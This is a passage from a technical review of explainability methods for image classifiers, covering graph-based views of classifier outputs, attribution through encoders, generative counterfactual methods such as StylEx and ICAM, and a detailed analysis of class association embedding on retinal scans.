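Suppose a group of retinal scans has probabilities of CNV from 0.1 to 0.9. Splitting it in half with a 10 per cent overlap gives one group from 0.1 to 0.54 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. A scan at 0.52 belongs to both groups and links them in the final graph. If the upper group contains scans with fluid and scans with bright scar-like material, and no neighbour links connect the two kinds, they become separate pieces even though the classifier gives them the same probabilities. The graph can therefore show subtypes without anyone having to guess how many there are.

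Liu and colleagues applied this to a ResNet50 whose last layer they had retrained on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Church interiors separated from exteriors, and close-ups of one golf ball separated from piles of balls and from people playing golf. Near the petrol pumps, they found seven training photographs labelled "cassette player" that showed cars. When they retrained the last layer 100 times, the classifier disagreed with the wrong label for only 1.3 of the seven photographs on average, so a list of its errors would have missed most of them. But in 74 of the 100 resulting graphs, all seven sat close together beside images of another class, and in the other 26, four to six did. None of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of seven met the same criteria.

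The method also works on large collections and can compare two classifiers on one graph. It took about seven hours to process 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with the probabilities from ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, and it divided each class into an average of 3.5 clusters. AlexNet recognised screwdrivers reliably only when the handle and tip were clearly visible. ResNet-50 also recognised them when the picture showed just the tip, part of the handle, or a person using one.

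In the gene-variant example, a classifier predicted which mutations of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. It was trained on half of the 23,376 recorded variants, using features from a network that processes long stretches of DNA. The clusters corresponded to different stretches of the gene, as expected, because nearby mutations change nearly the same DNA and so get similar features. The kind of mutation also mattered. In the coding regions examined, insertions, deletions and duplications made up 70 per cent of the variants predicted to be harmful and 6 per cent of those predicted to be harmless. This makes biological sense, because inserting or deleting DNA can alter everything after it in the protein, while changing a single letter usually alters at most one building block.

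They also used the graph to find probable mistakes. They spread the known labels of the training variants along the links and gave each prediction an error score, which was higher when the labels reaching it disagreed with it. A wrong prediction scored higher than a correct one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the score was the classifier's own uncertainty. Reversing the predictions with the highest error scores raised test accuracy from 78 to 86 per cent. Much of the information behind this gain came from the true training labels, so it shows that the features group similar variants together but reveals little about how the classifier decides.

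A similar procedure on chest X-rays flagged 265 of 810 test images as probably mislabelled. Expert readings confirmed 138 of them, compared with about 73 expected in a random selection of the same size. The graph is useful for finding images to check, but about half of those it flagged were false alarms.

In the gene data, neighbours on the graph came from the same coding region more often than neighbours on t-SNE or UMAP plots did. UMAP did better with ten dimensions than with two, so part of the graph's advantage comes from not being limited to two dimensions. However, the graph needs many real inputs, shows nothing between them, and requires the user to choose the size at which splitting stops. If that size is too large, small classes blend into others, and if it is too small, the drawing breaks into too many pieces to inspect.

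### Tracing a position back to the input

A reader can tell directly from PCA's weights why an input landed where it did on the map, but t-SNE provides no formula for computing a position from an input.

Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, work around this by training a network to imitate the finished map. Let zᵢ be the position of input xᵢ. They train an encoder e to make the average of ‖e(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖² as small as possible. The encoder is a formula, so standard methods for explaining networks apply to it, and it can place new inputs on the map. The main method they use is integrated gradients. It moves from a neutral baseline input x⁰ to the input x in a straight line and gives variable j the following share of map coordinate l:

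(xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂e_l/∂xⱼ dt,

with the slope ∂e_l/∂xⱼ taken at x⁰ + t(x − x⁰). The shares add up to e_l(x) − e_l(x⁰), the distance the input has moved along that coordinate. Suppose a coordinate equals twice the mound height plus half the fluid area, and the baseline has neither. A scan with mound height 5 and fluid area 6 sits at 13 on that coordinate, of which the mounds contribute 10 and the fluid 3.

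Jung and colleagues tested this on a t-SNE map of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. There is no known correct answer for which pixels determine a point's position, so they compared their results with the pixels that mattered to a classifier trained on the digit labels. The average correlation was 0.38, compared with about zero for two earlier methods that fit simple models around each point. On a map of immune cells, the most influential genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, which biologists already use to identify them. Known marker genes also ranked highest for natural killer cells, although those cells had no clear region of their own on the map.

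One version of the method adds a decoder that rebuilds each input from its position on the map, which helps identify inputs that the map represents poorly. In a map of mouse brain cells, the decoder rebuilt astrocytes badly, and the top ten genes for astrocytes included no consistent markers. Jung and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions from that part of the map.

The explanation applies to the imitation, as they acknowledge. Two networks can place every input in the same spot while relying on different variables, especially when the variables are correlated, as neighbouring pixels in a retinal scan are. The maps in that work also came directly from the data, without a classifier. For a map of a classifier's features, one could train the encoder on the pixels and get a heat map for each coordinate, with the usual limits of heat maps.

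## How do generative models find the factors a classifier responds to?

A decoder can show what a scan would look like somewhere else on the map, whereas a heat map for a map coordinate only marks the pixels that influence the scan's position. Starting from a scan's code, a researcher can move in one direction in small steps, decode an image at each step and run the classifier on it. If the mounds under the retina grow along the way, the probability of drusen rises with them and nothing else in the image changes, the classifier very probably responds to mounds. This is an experiment on the classifier, so it gives stronger evidence than a pattern on a plot. Inverse projections allow the same test, but they decode from only two numbers, while the codes in this section have up to 512 and can hold far more detail.

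*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) uses a decoder to replace LIME's perturbed images with more realistic ones. The method generates codes near that of the image being explained, discards those that a discriminator rates as implausible, decodes the rest and has the classifier label the resulting images. It then fits a small decision tree to the codes and labels. Codes that satisfy the tree's rule for the original image decode into examples with the same label, and codes that break the rule decode into counterexamples.

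The decoder limits how good the explanation can be. If it can't reproduce a feature that the classifier uses, moving through its codes will never reveal that feature. On small colour photographs, the generative model used by Guidotti and colleagues had a reconstruction error of 20.3 for training images and 45.1 for new ones.

### Moving along the data until the label changes

The smallest change that flips a classifier's label is often a faint pattern of noise that nobody can see, which explains little. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, avoid such changes by searching only among images that a generator can produce. They train the generator G on the data without involving the classifier f. For an image x and a target label t, they look for the code z that minimises

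L(x, G(z)) + λ ℓ(f(G(z)), t).

The first term measures how far the decoded image is from the original, the second is the classifier's loss for the target label, and λ sets their relative weight. The search starts at the code of x and uses gradient descent until the predicted label changes.

For handwritten digits, each represented by a code of 100 numbers, one path led from a 5 to a 7. Some images along it looked like 7s to a person, but the classifier labelled them 8.

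In their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested for bias by training two classifiers to tell black hair from blond. They trained the first on all suitable faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the second only on black-haired men and blond women. They then used a separate gender classifier, about 99 per cent accurate, to check whether a face changed gender when they altered it to cross the hair-colour boundary. This happened for 17 per cent of faces with the first classifier and 43 per cent with the second. Among blond women, the figure rose from 5 to 50 per cent.

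The generator probably accounts for some of these changes. Even with the first classifier, 46 per cent of black-haired men changed gender. If the collection contains few blond men, the closest realistic blond face may well be a woman's, whatever the classifier relies on. The difference between the two classifiers is therefore more informative than either figure alone. Joshi and colleagues list their method's reliance on the generator as a limitation.

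A path of this kind also changes many features at once. With the second classifier, the background often changed more than the hair, and it isn't possible to tell from the path alone which of these differences changed the label.

### Separating the factors that matter from those that don't

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the code into two parts. The K numbers in α should influence the classifier's output Y, and the L numbers in β should account for the remaining variation in the images. They train a decoder g to maximise

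C(α, Y) + λ D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

C measures the influence of α on the output. It is the mutual information

I(α; Y) = E[ log( p(α, Y) / (p(α) p(Y)) ) ],

which is zero when α reveals nothing about the label and grows as α determines the label more completely. Suppose α has two equally likely values, one giving a 90 per cent probability of "diseased" and the other 10 per cent. Then C equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs, about 0.37 nats as in the DeepView example. With probabilities of 100 and 0 per cent, C would reach its maximum for two classes, log 2 or about 0.69.

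Mutual information usually measures only association, but here it also measures the causal effect of α on the classifier's output Y, because the method draws α and β independently. No hidden common cause can link α to Y, so setting α to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value. This holds for images that the decoder generates, and it depends on the model's assumption that α and β are independent.

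D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data. Without it, the decoder could raise C by generating strange images that produce extreme outputs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate the balance with a classifier on a plane that gives a positive label only when two conditions hold. With a small λ, both factors in α point in nearly the same direction, the one that changes the output most, but as λ grows they become closer to perpendicular and represent the data better. A linear classifier doesn't create this conflict. If the data are spread equally in all directions, the best single α lies exactly along the direction in which the classifier's score changes, and every β is perpendicular to it.

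To choose K, L and λ, they first train with no α factors and add β factors until D stops improving. Then they convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ each time until D has nearly recovered. They stop when another conversion no longer increases C.

For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one α factor, seven β factors and λ = 0.05. Changing the α factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and the label changed too. Changing a β factor altered the digit's thickness or slant but not its label. For a network that distinguishes T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure gave two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value greatly reduced the network's accuracy, but replacing a β factor had almost no effect.

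In both cases the procedure chose one α factor fewer than the number of classes, which is also the number of independent class probabilities. This makes sense because mutual information cannot increase further once α determines the output. A weakness is that the objective does not reward storing subtypes in α. If a retinal classifier gives the same output for CNV with fluid and CNV with scar-like material, the difference between them will probably end up in β, along with brightness and tilt.

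### Training the generator with the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) note in *Explaining in Style* that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method works only on small images. Their own method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic images through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers that adjusts its output. Together these lists form the StyleSpace, in which a single coordinate often controls one visible attribute, such as pupil size.

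A generator trained only to draw realistic images may leave out details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore trains an encoder E and a generator G with the classifier C in the loop. The encoder turns an image x into a code, and the generator receives this code together with the classifier's output C(x) and draws a reconstruction x′. The training loss is the sum of four parts:

- The adversarial loss makes the images look real.
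- A regularisation term from StyleGAN2 stabilises the generator.
- The reconstruction loss compares x′ with x by pixels, by a measure of perceived similarity and by their codes.
- The classifier loss, D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], is zero when the reconstruction gets the same class probabilities as the original.

A search procedure called AttFind then finds the coordinates that affect the classifier's score. To explain class y, it takes a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes, moves each coordinate of each image up and down, and records the change in the score for y. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring any coordinate that raises the score in both directions. It then removes the images on which the selected coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest until it has enough coordinates or no images remain.

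Removing images keeps the list varied. Suppose coordinate A raises the score for DME by 3, 3 and 0 on three normal scans, and coordinate B raises it by 0, 1 and 4. A has the higher average, so AttFind selects it first. With a threshold of 2, AttFind then removes the first two scans and selects B for the third. A coordinate that mostly duplicated A would have raised the average across all three scans nearly as much as A, but would not raise the third scan's score.

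Lang and colleagues measured the effect of training with the classifier by adjusting up to ten selected coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counting how many images changed label.

| Classifier | Label changed, ordinary generator | Label changed, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, DME or not | 0% | 100% |
| Leaves, healthy or sick | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
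| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The retinal images are photographs of the back of the eye, not OCT scans. The ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas, so changing its coordinates could not add signs of the disease. For faces, the ordinary generator produced all the features the classifier used. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing the label in 94 per cent of the images took 40 coordinates.

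A coordinate can change the label without controlling a single recognisable feature. The risk is greater here because the generator receives C(x) as an input, so a coordinate could partly just raise or lower the classifier's output. Lang and colleagues tested this by showing people animations of two attributes and asking which one they had just seen on other images. People were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65 to 91 per cent for attributes that an earlier method selected from an ordinary StyleSpace. The study covered faces, pets and leaves, but not the retinal images, where the gain from classifier training was largest.

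### A shared space for class information

StylEx ranks individual coordinates of a space that describes the whole image, not just its class. *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) puts class information from brain scans in a separate space shared by all classes. *ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to predict continuous quantities such as age. The method is the closest rival to class association embedding.

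The method uses two encoders. The content encoder should capture what is irrelevant to the class, such as the overall shape of the brain and its folds. A discriminator predicts the class from the content code, and the encoder learns to make those predictions no better than chance. The attribute encoder should capture everything relevant to the class. A classification layer predicts the class from the attribute code, which forces the code to contain that information, and ICAM-reg adds a second layer that predicts the continuous quantity. Another loss term keeps the attribute codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so that random draws from it are also usable codes.

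Training swaps attributes between a healthy scan x and a diseased scan y. The generator combines the content of x with the attributes of y to make v, and the content of y with the attributes of x to make u. A second discriminator checks that both look real and belong to the intended class. The method then encodes v and u and swaps their attributes back, which should recover x and y. Because of this swapping back, training doesn't need scans of the same person with and without the disease. The difference v − x shows what the first swap changed, and a penalty on its size discourages needless changes.

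To transform a single scan, the method draws random attribute codes until the classification layer assigns one to the other class, then combines that code with the scan's content. Repeating this for a patient's scan gives many possible healthy counterparts, whereas a single search path would give only one. The average and spread of the changes show which parts are consistent.

Sharing one attribute space across classes helped when Bass and colleagues compared ICAM with DRIT on brain slices with artificial lesions. DRIT is an earlier image-translation network that keeps a separate attribute space for each class. They scored how well the difference image matched the true lesions, with 1 for a perfect match. With attribute codes of 80 numbers in both methods, ICAM scored 0.44 for removing lesions and 0.33 for adding them, while DRIT scored 0.38 and 0.27. These gains are modest, and neither method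 located the lesions precisely. However, when moving between two diseased slices, ICAM could remove some lesions while adding others, whereas DRIT could only remove them. ICAM's attribute space therefore encoded which lesions a slice had, as well as whether it had any.

The same property is useful for studying brain age. Bass and colleagues compared pairs of people of the same age to whom the network assigned different ages, and decoded the path between their attribute codes to see how the two brains differed.

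ICAM and ICAM-reg include a classification layer that learns from the dataset's labels with the rest of the model, and the attribute space describes that layer's decisions. They don't explain an existing classifier, so if a hospital already uses one, the attribute space may have little to do with it.

### Directions from a single image

Training a new generator for every classifier takes a lot of computation, and the methods of Joshi, O'Shaughnessy and Lang also require gradients from the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) avoids both requirements. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder produces an image by removing noise in small steps. A code of 512 numbers guides the decoder and contains most of what the image shows, while the starting noise determines small details such as individual strands of hair.

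The method starts with one source image. It makes thousands of small random changes to the image's code, decodes each altered code and records two numbers, the classifier's score f and the visual difference s from the original. A small network, the proxy, then learns to predict f and s from the code. The proxy has gradients even though the classifier provides none, so the method can compute

d = ∇( f̂(z) + λ ŝ(z) ),

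where f̂ and ŝ are the proxy's predictions at the code z. Moving against d lowers the classifier's score fastest for a given visual change. Sobieski and Biecek call this the g-direction. They also compute h-directions, the directions along which the proxy's prediction curves most strongly. These are at right angles to each other, so they tend to produce different visible changes.

Surprisingly, a direction found from one face also worked on nearly all the others. For each new image, the method tries 128 step sizes along the same direction and keeps the best result. One g-direction changed the perceived age of 96.0 per cent of faces in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and another changed the "smile" label of 97.5 per cent. On chest X-rays, the share of labels changed ranged from 74.7 per cent for lung lesions to 91.4 per cent for lung opacity. For collapsed lung tissue, the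 g-direction changed 78.3 per cent of the labels, but one h-direction changed 99.2 per cent.

Even with one image, the method needs many queries to the classifier. In tests of how much data the proxy needed, the results stopped improving at about 8,000 altered images, although 1,000 gave nearly the same results. Each altered image requires a query, and each new image needs up to 128 more. The method could therefore be expensive if a company charges for every prediction, or impractical if it limits their number.

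The directions are also hard to interpret, even when they change the label reliably. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the age experiment with five source images. The five resulting directions worked about equally well, changing the label of 96.4 per cent of faces on average, but they altered the skin, eyes and chin in different ways. A single direction also changed different features in different people, such as the skin and mouth of one woman and the upper lip of two men. There is evidently no unique "age direction" in this space, so finding one that works does not show that the classifier depends on the particular features it changes.

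The X-ray results seem to conflict with those of StylEx, where a generator trained without the classifier failed completely on retinal images. A diffusion autoencoder reconstructs images very accurately, which probably helps it keep the small signs of disease that the ordinary GAN lost. The tests also edited images differently, since StylEx changed up to ten separate coordinates and a g-direction can change all 512 at once.

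### Attributes with names

A direction or a style coordinate has no label, so a person has to look at the images and decide what changed. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) starts with named attributes instead. Its method, DiffEx, gives a few images to a model that processes both pictures and text, and prompts it for a hierarchy of attributes. For birds, "beak" branches into beak colour and beak shape, and beak shape into "hooked", "curved" and so on. A text-guided image editor then adds each attribute to a set of test images. Neither model needs further training.

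In the 2025 CVPR version, Kazimi and colleagues define an attribute's influence as the absolute difference between the classifier's average score on the edited images and its average score on the originals. Opposite effects can therefore cancel out. If an attribute raises the score by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its influence is zero. The 2024 version averages the absolute changes instead, which would give an influence of 2.

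Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx works down the hierarchy. It scores the broad groups, keeps a fixed number of those above a threshold and expands only these. It keeps a more specific attribute only if it influences the classifier more than its parent does. This search can miss an important detail in a group that has little influence as a whole.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, DiffEx found that a collar made the label "dog" much more likely, perhaps because more of the dogs in the training photographs wore one. It also found changes that had a large effect only in combination. Changing either the lip colour or the eye make-up in a portrait barely affected the age predicted by another classifier, but changing both made the predicted age much lower.

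DiffEx produced longer lists of attributes than StylEx, including ten for retinal photographs where StylEx had four. This is weak evidence of which method is more complete, because StylEx's list contains only the attributes that its developers reported. Some of the retinal entries, such as "glaucoma" and "cataract", are names of diseases, so a doctor would still want to know how the editor changed the images for them.

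In a study with 35 participants, people identified the edited attribute of a bird 88.4 per cent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 per cent with StylEx and 53 per cent with a heat map. However, the DiffEx group saw the attribute's name next to the image, so its high score is unsurprising. Another 50 people rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and gave about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. An edit that also changes something else can make an attribute seem influential when it isn't, and Kazimi and colleagues warn that this matters most for medical images. DiffEx also can't discover patterns that are missing from the text model's output, including any subtype that doctors have not yet named.

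### Directions or positions

The methods differ in what they need from the classifier and in what a reader gets at the end.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | gradients | a path for each image |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | probabilities and gradients | a few factors that affect the output, and others that don't |
| Lang and colleagues | outputs and gradients | a ranked list of coordinates for each class |
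| Bass and colleagues | none, since the model trains its own | a shared space of class information |
| Sobieski and Biecek | outputs only | directions that change a given decision |
| Kazimi and colleagues | outputs only | a ranked list of named attributes |

A list of directions is enough to show what would change a label, or whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a collar, but it doesn't organise the inputs. Two CNV scans can have the same top-ranked directions even if one looks almost like drusen and the other shows an advanced scar. Four retinal classes also make six pairs to compare, and directions from separate searches don't show how the classes are arranged relative to each other.

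In a shared space, every scan has a position, and one set of coordinates describes the differences both between and within classes. A researcher can look for clusters among the CNV scans, or decode the path from any scan to any other. StylEx's StyleSpace also gives each image a position, but it mixes class information with pose, lighting and all other image features. The α factors of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues isolate class information much better and work with an existing classifier, but their training does little to encourage preserving subtypes. ICAM-reg's attribute space can represent subtypes, but the method trains its own classifier.

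## How does class association embedding build one manifold for all classes?

Class association embedding gives every image two codes, a short one for class information and a long one for everything else, and places the short codes of all classes in one space. *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on two collections of eye images. The 2024 conference paper by Xie and colleagues kept the same losses and weights and extended the tests to brain scans, chest X-rays and faces. Like ICAM, the method swaps codes between images and then swaps them back. It differs from ICAM mainly in how it forces class information out of the long code.

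### The networks and the two codes

The encoder has two branches. E_c turns an image into the class-associated code c, a list of 8 numbers, and E_s turns it into the individual code s, a stack of 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers. In the 2023 version, E_c has six convolution layers, which compute each output from a small patch of the previous layer. E_s has three convolution layers followed by six residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input.

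The individual code s is larger than the image. It has 256 × 64 × 64 = 1,048,576 numbers, while a 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 in colour or 65,536 in greyscale. An ordinary autoencoder discards information because its code is too short to hold everything. Here s could hold a complete copy of the scan, including any lesions, and c would then be unnecessary for reconstructing it. Only training keeps class information out of s. Because c is small, most individual details have to go into s.

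The decoder G takes both codes and produces an image. Its residual blocks use a step called adaptive instance normalisation, which changes each grid h of features to

γ (h − m)/σ + β,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that grid. A small network computes the scale γ and the shift β, presumably from c, as is usual in generators of this design. Each γ and β applies to a whole grid, so the eight numbers mostly control how strongly a feature appears and not where. If a researcher gives one eye the class-associated code of another, the position of the new lesion will therefore probably depend on the anatomy stored in s.

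The discriminator has two outputs. D_r estimates whether an image is real or synthetic, and D_c estimates its class. D_c can learn from the labels during training, or the classifier being explained can replace it. This choice affects what the finished manifold describes.

### One training step

Suppose a training step uses a normal scan x_A and a drusen scan x_B.

1. The encoder computes the codes (c_A, s_A) and (c_B, s_B), and the decoder rebuilds each scan from its own codes.
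2. The decoder swaps the class-associated codes. G(c_B, s_A) should look like eye A with drusen, and G(c_A, s_B) like eye B without them.
3. The encoder processes the two synthetic scans. From the first it should recover c_B and s_A, and from the second c_A and s_B.
4. The decoder swaps the class-associated codes back. It combines the original c_A with the individual code recovered from the first synthetic scan, which should give x_A again, and does the same for x_B.

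Nobody has a scan of eye A with drusen to compare with the image from step 2. As in ICAM, swapping back solves this, because step 4 should reproduce the original scan.

Each training round first updates the discriminator with the other networks fixed, then updates the encoder and decoder. Training on the retinal scans took 17.5 hours, compared with 27.3 for ICAM-reg and 46.3 for StylEx.

In the papers, the two images can come from any two different classes, but the public code appears to be more restrictive. In the group's code repository, *XAI-CODE*, xrt11 tells users to put all normal training images in one folder and all abnormal ones in another, and labels the generated images as going from normal to abnormal. This suggests that every pair contains a normal scan, so CNV and drusen scans never exchange codes directly. If so, the positions of the three diseases relative to each other depend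 only on the shared encoder and decoder and on D_c, which has to distinguish the diseases.

The repository also links to the leaky version 2 of the retinal collection, but the image counts in the 2023 preprint match version 3.

### The losses

The encoder and decoder minimise a weighted sum of six losses. In the table, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences, P_real is the probability from D_r that an image is real, and P_B is the probability from D_c that it belongs to the class of x_B. Each loss has a counterpart with A and B exchanged.

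| Loss | Formula | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖G(c_A, s_A) − x_A‖₁ | the two codes together keep the whole image | 10 |
| Class-code recovery | ‖E_c(G(c_A, s_B)) − c_A‖₁ | c means the same in any eye | 1 |
| Individual-code recovery | ‖E_s(G(c_B, s_A)) − s_A‖₁ | changing c leaves s alone | 1 |
| Cycle | ‖G(c_A, E_s(G(c_B, s_A))) − x_A‖₁ | swapping back restores the original | 10 |
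| Realism | −log P_real(G(c_B, s_A)) | swapped images look real | 1 |
| Class | −log P_B(G(c_B, s_A)) | the class follows c | 1 |

The discriminator minimises its own loss,

−log(1 − P_real(G(c_B, s_A))) − log P_real(x_B) − 2 log P_A(x_A),

again with a mirror image. The first two terms train it to separate synthetic images from real ones. The last, with double weight, trains it to classify. It uses only real images for this, so early synthetic scans with badly drawn mounds can't distort its idea of drusen.

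Xie and colleagues gave the two image losses a weight of 10 to compare images in fine detail, but the class loss still has far more influence when lesions are small. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the program averages the differences over the 65,536 pixels of a scan. If the decoder leaves out a druse of 300 pixels and gets each of them wrong by 0.5, the reconstruction loss rises by 10 × 150/65,536, or about 0.02. If a swapped image that should show drusen gets only a 10 per cent probability of drusen, the class loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. A missing pocket of fluid that covers 10,000 pixels would add about 0.76 to the reconstruction loss, which is much closer to the class loss.

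The losses also conflict. To bring the cycle loss to zero for a drusen scan, the decoder has to restore every mound with its exact size and position. It has only the eight numbers of c_B, which can hardly describe a dozen mounds precisely, and an individual code that the encoder extracted from a synthetic scan without visible mounds. The networks could reduce the loss further by leaving traces of the mounds in the normal-looking scan, too faint for a person or D_c to detect but strong enough for the encoder to use. The individual code may therefore keep some information about lesions. A class-swap test could miss this information because it checks only which label the classifier assigns.

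### Why mixed images reveal misplaced information

Xie and colleagues call their training scheme building-block coherency feature extraction. The idea is that the features of a class tend to occur together, so an image that combines features of two classes, which they call a chimera, often looks wrong.

Suppose the individual code s of a drusen scan still contains information about the mounds, and the decoder combines it with the class-associated code of a normal scan. The chimera should be normal but has visible mounds, so D_c probably labels it "drusen" and the class loss rises. If training pairs the drusen scan with a DME scan instead, the chimera has both mounds and fluid-filled spaces. D_c may well label it DME, but if real scans seldom show both, D_r will tend to rate it as synthetic, which raises the realism loss. In both cases, training pushes the information about the mounds out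 of s. The decoder still needs that information to reconstruct the original scan, so it has to go into c.

The method repeats this with many partners because one accidental match would not reveal much. The balanced retinal training set has 8,000 normal scans and 24,000 abnormal ones, which can form 192 million pairs. Training draws from these pairs at random, though on a small dataset it can go through every pair.

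StylEx looks for influential coordinates only after training its generator. Xie and colleagues argue that such a search depends on how training happened to arrange the coordinates, ignores interactions between them and often returns many of them. Their method instead shapes the code during training, so that related features can share a few numbers.

It is also more likely to preserve subtypes than the mutual-information objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which does not reward separating CNV with fluid from CNV with scar-like material. Class association embedding may combine s from either kind of scan with the class-associated code of a normal eye, and the result must look normal. Therefore s must leave out both the fluid and the scar, and c must record which was present so that the decoder can rebuild the scan.

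The pressure to remove class features from s weakens when two classes share features. Drusen and early CNV often occur in the same eye, so a scan that combines them looks real, and D_c may accept it as CNV. Swaps between those two classes would do little to remove mounds from s, but swaps with normal scans would still remove them, which is a good reason to include a normal scan in every pair.

The opposite error, individual information in c, is harder to prevent. Suppose one of the eight numbers in c recorded a scan's overall brightness. After a swap, eye A would take on the brightness of eye B. The synthetic scan would still look real and have the right class, the encoder could recover both codes, and swapping back would restore the original brightness, so none of the six losses would increase. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that training does not penalise useless features in c, and rely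 on its small size to keep them out. But they used eight numbers for every dataset, including the two-class ones, where a single number can determine the label. That leaves room for individual information, so someone who finds a cluster of codes should check whether it reflects a subtype or a scanner setting.

### Does the mapping preserve topology?

According to Xie and colleagues, the two code-recovery losses make the class-associated space homeomorphic, or topology-preserving. A homeomorphism is a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions, so it can stretch and bend a shape but cannot tear it or join separate parts.

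A short argument supports the claim for a single eye. With the individual code s fixed, let g(c) = G(c, s) be the image that the decoder produces from c. Suppose that re-encoding recovers the code exactly, so that E_c(g(c)) = c for every c in some region. Different codes in the region then give different images, because E_c returns only one code for each image. The decoder is continuous, and so is E_c, which inverts g on these images, so the codes in the region and the images they produce have the same topology. A loop of codes gives a closed loop of images, and a path between two codes gives an unbroken series of images.

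In practice, training makes the recovery error small but not zero. If the error never exceeds ε, only codes within 2ε of each other can decode to the same image. But the loss averages the error over codes of training images, and there may be few or no such codes in the gap between two classes. The error could be much larger there, and paths from one class to another have to cross this gap.

The argument also doesn't show that the map preserves distances. Suppose a code is a single number t and the decoder draws a mound of height t³. An encoder that takes the cube root of the height recovers t exactly, so the map is a homeomorphism. But moving from t = 0 to t = 1 raises the mound by 1 unit, and moving from t = 1 to t = 2 raises it by 7. Equal distances between codes can correspond to very different changes in the eye, so the width of a gap, the density of a cluster and the midpoint of a path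 have no guaranteed meaning. Straightness has none either, since other networks could achieve the same losses with a curved version of the space.

The claim also fails for the map from images to class-associated codes, which is many-to-one by design. Two eyes with the same kind of drusen should get the same c even if one retina is tilted and the other is level, but a homeomorphism can't map different images to the same code. So the eight-number space does not preserve the topology of the image collection, and a hole or a disconnected piece among the codes need not correspond to one among the scans.

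The argument for a single manifold depends only on the class-code recovery loss. Xie and colleagues also consider the individual-code loss essential, because they think that without it the individual space becomes uneven, which makes the class-associated codes drift. They point to ICAM-reg, which has a loss like the class-code recovery loss but none like the individual-code loss, and whose classes merge into one rounded cloud. The comparison is not conclusive because ICAM-reg also pulls its attribute codes towards a bell-shaped distribution, which could produce the same cloud. Retraining class association embedding without the individual-code loss would be a more direct test.

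If both codes were recovered exactly, every combination of c and s would also give a different image, so any class pattern could appear in any eye. Real eyes may not separate so cleanly into class and individual features. The swapped images keep the contour of the eye that supplies s, but swelling from diabetic macular edema also changes the retina's contour. The contour then depends on both the disease and the person, and the method has to encode it in c, s or both.

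### From a straight path to a heat map

To explain one scan, Xie and colleagues choose a reference scan from another class and draw a straight line between the two class-associated codes. If c₀ belongs to the scan and c₁ to the reference, the points on the line are

c(t) = (1 − t) c₀ + t c₁,

with t running from 0 to 1. The decoder combines each point with the scan's own individual code s₀, giving a series of images G(c(t), s₀) of the same eye. The series can stop as soon as the classifier's label changes. In one example, they moved the code of a normal scan towards that of a diseased one, and a lesion gradually developed while the rest of the eye stayed recognisable.

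The series also gives a heat map. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the images in order and p_k the probability that the classifier gives image x_k for the original class. With the weights that Xie and colleagues describe, the heat map is

S = Σ (p_{k−1} − p_k) |x_k − x_{k−1}|,

with one value for each pixel. Steps that change the classifier's output the most contribute the most.

Suppose the probability of drusen falls from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.30, then 0.05 over three steps. The first step mainly brightens the background, the second flattens the mounds and the third removes the rest of them. The three difference images are weighted by the drops in probability, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.25, so the mounds stand out and the background almost disappears. For straight paths, Xie and colleagues often use a shortcut and compare only the last image with the original. The brightening would then count in full, as would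 any error the decoder made in reproducing the scan. A straight line of codes generally doesn't produce a straight line of images, so the shortcut and the weighted sum can differ.

The main argument for using a path is that it avoids what Xie and colleagues call local traps. A method that starts from one image and follows the steepest fall in probability can settle on a feature that lowers the probability a little but never changes the label, such as the patch outside the retina that LIME highlighted. A path that ends at a real scan of another class should cross the boundary on the way if the class follows the code. The choice of reference scan still matters, because one with an unusual kind of normal retina will produce a different series, and so a different heat map, from a typical one. With four classes, a path from one disease to another may also pass through a third.

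Once trained, the method took 25 milliseconds on average to produce one heat map, compared with 19 seconds for LIME and 223 seconds for StylEx on the same computer. A user can therefore try many reference scans and see which changes appear every time.

### Routes through real scans

A straight line may pass through parts of the space that no real scan occupies, where the image may not make sense. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real scans in *A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation*.

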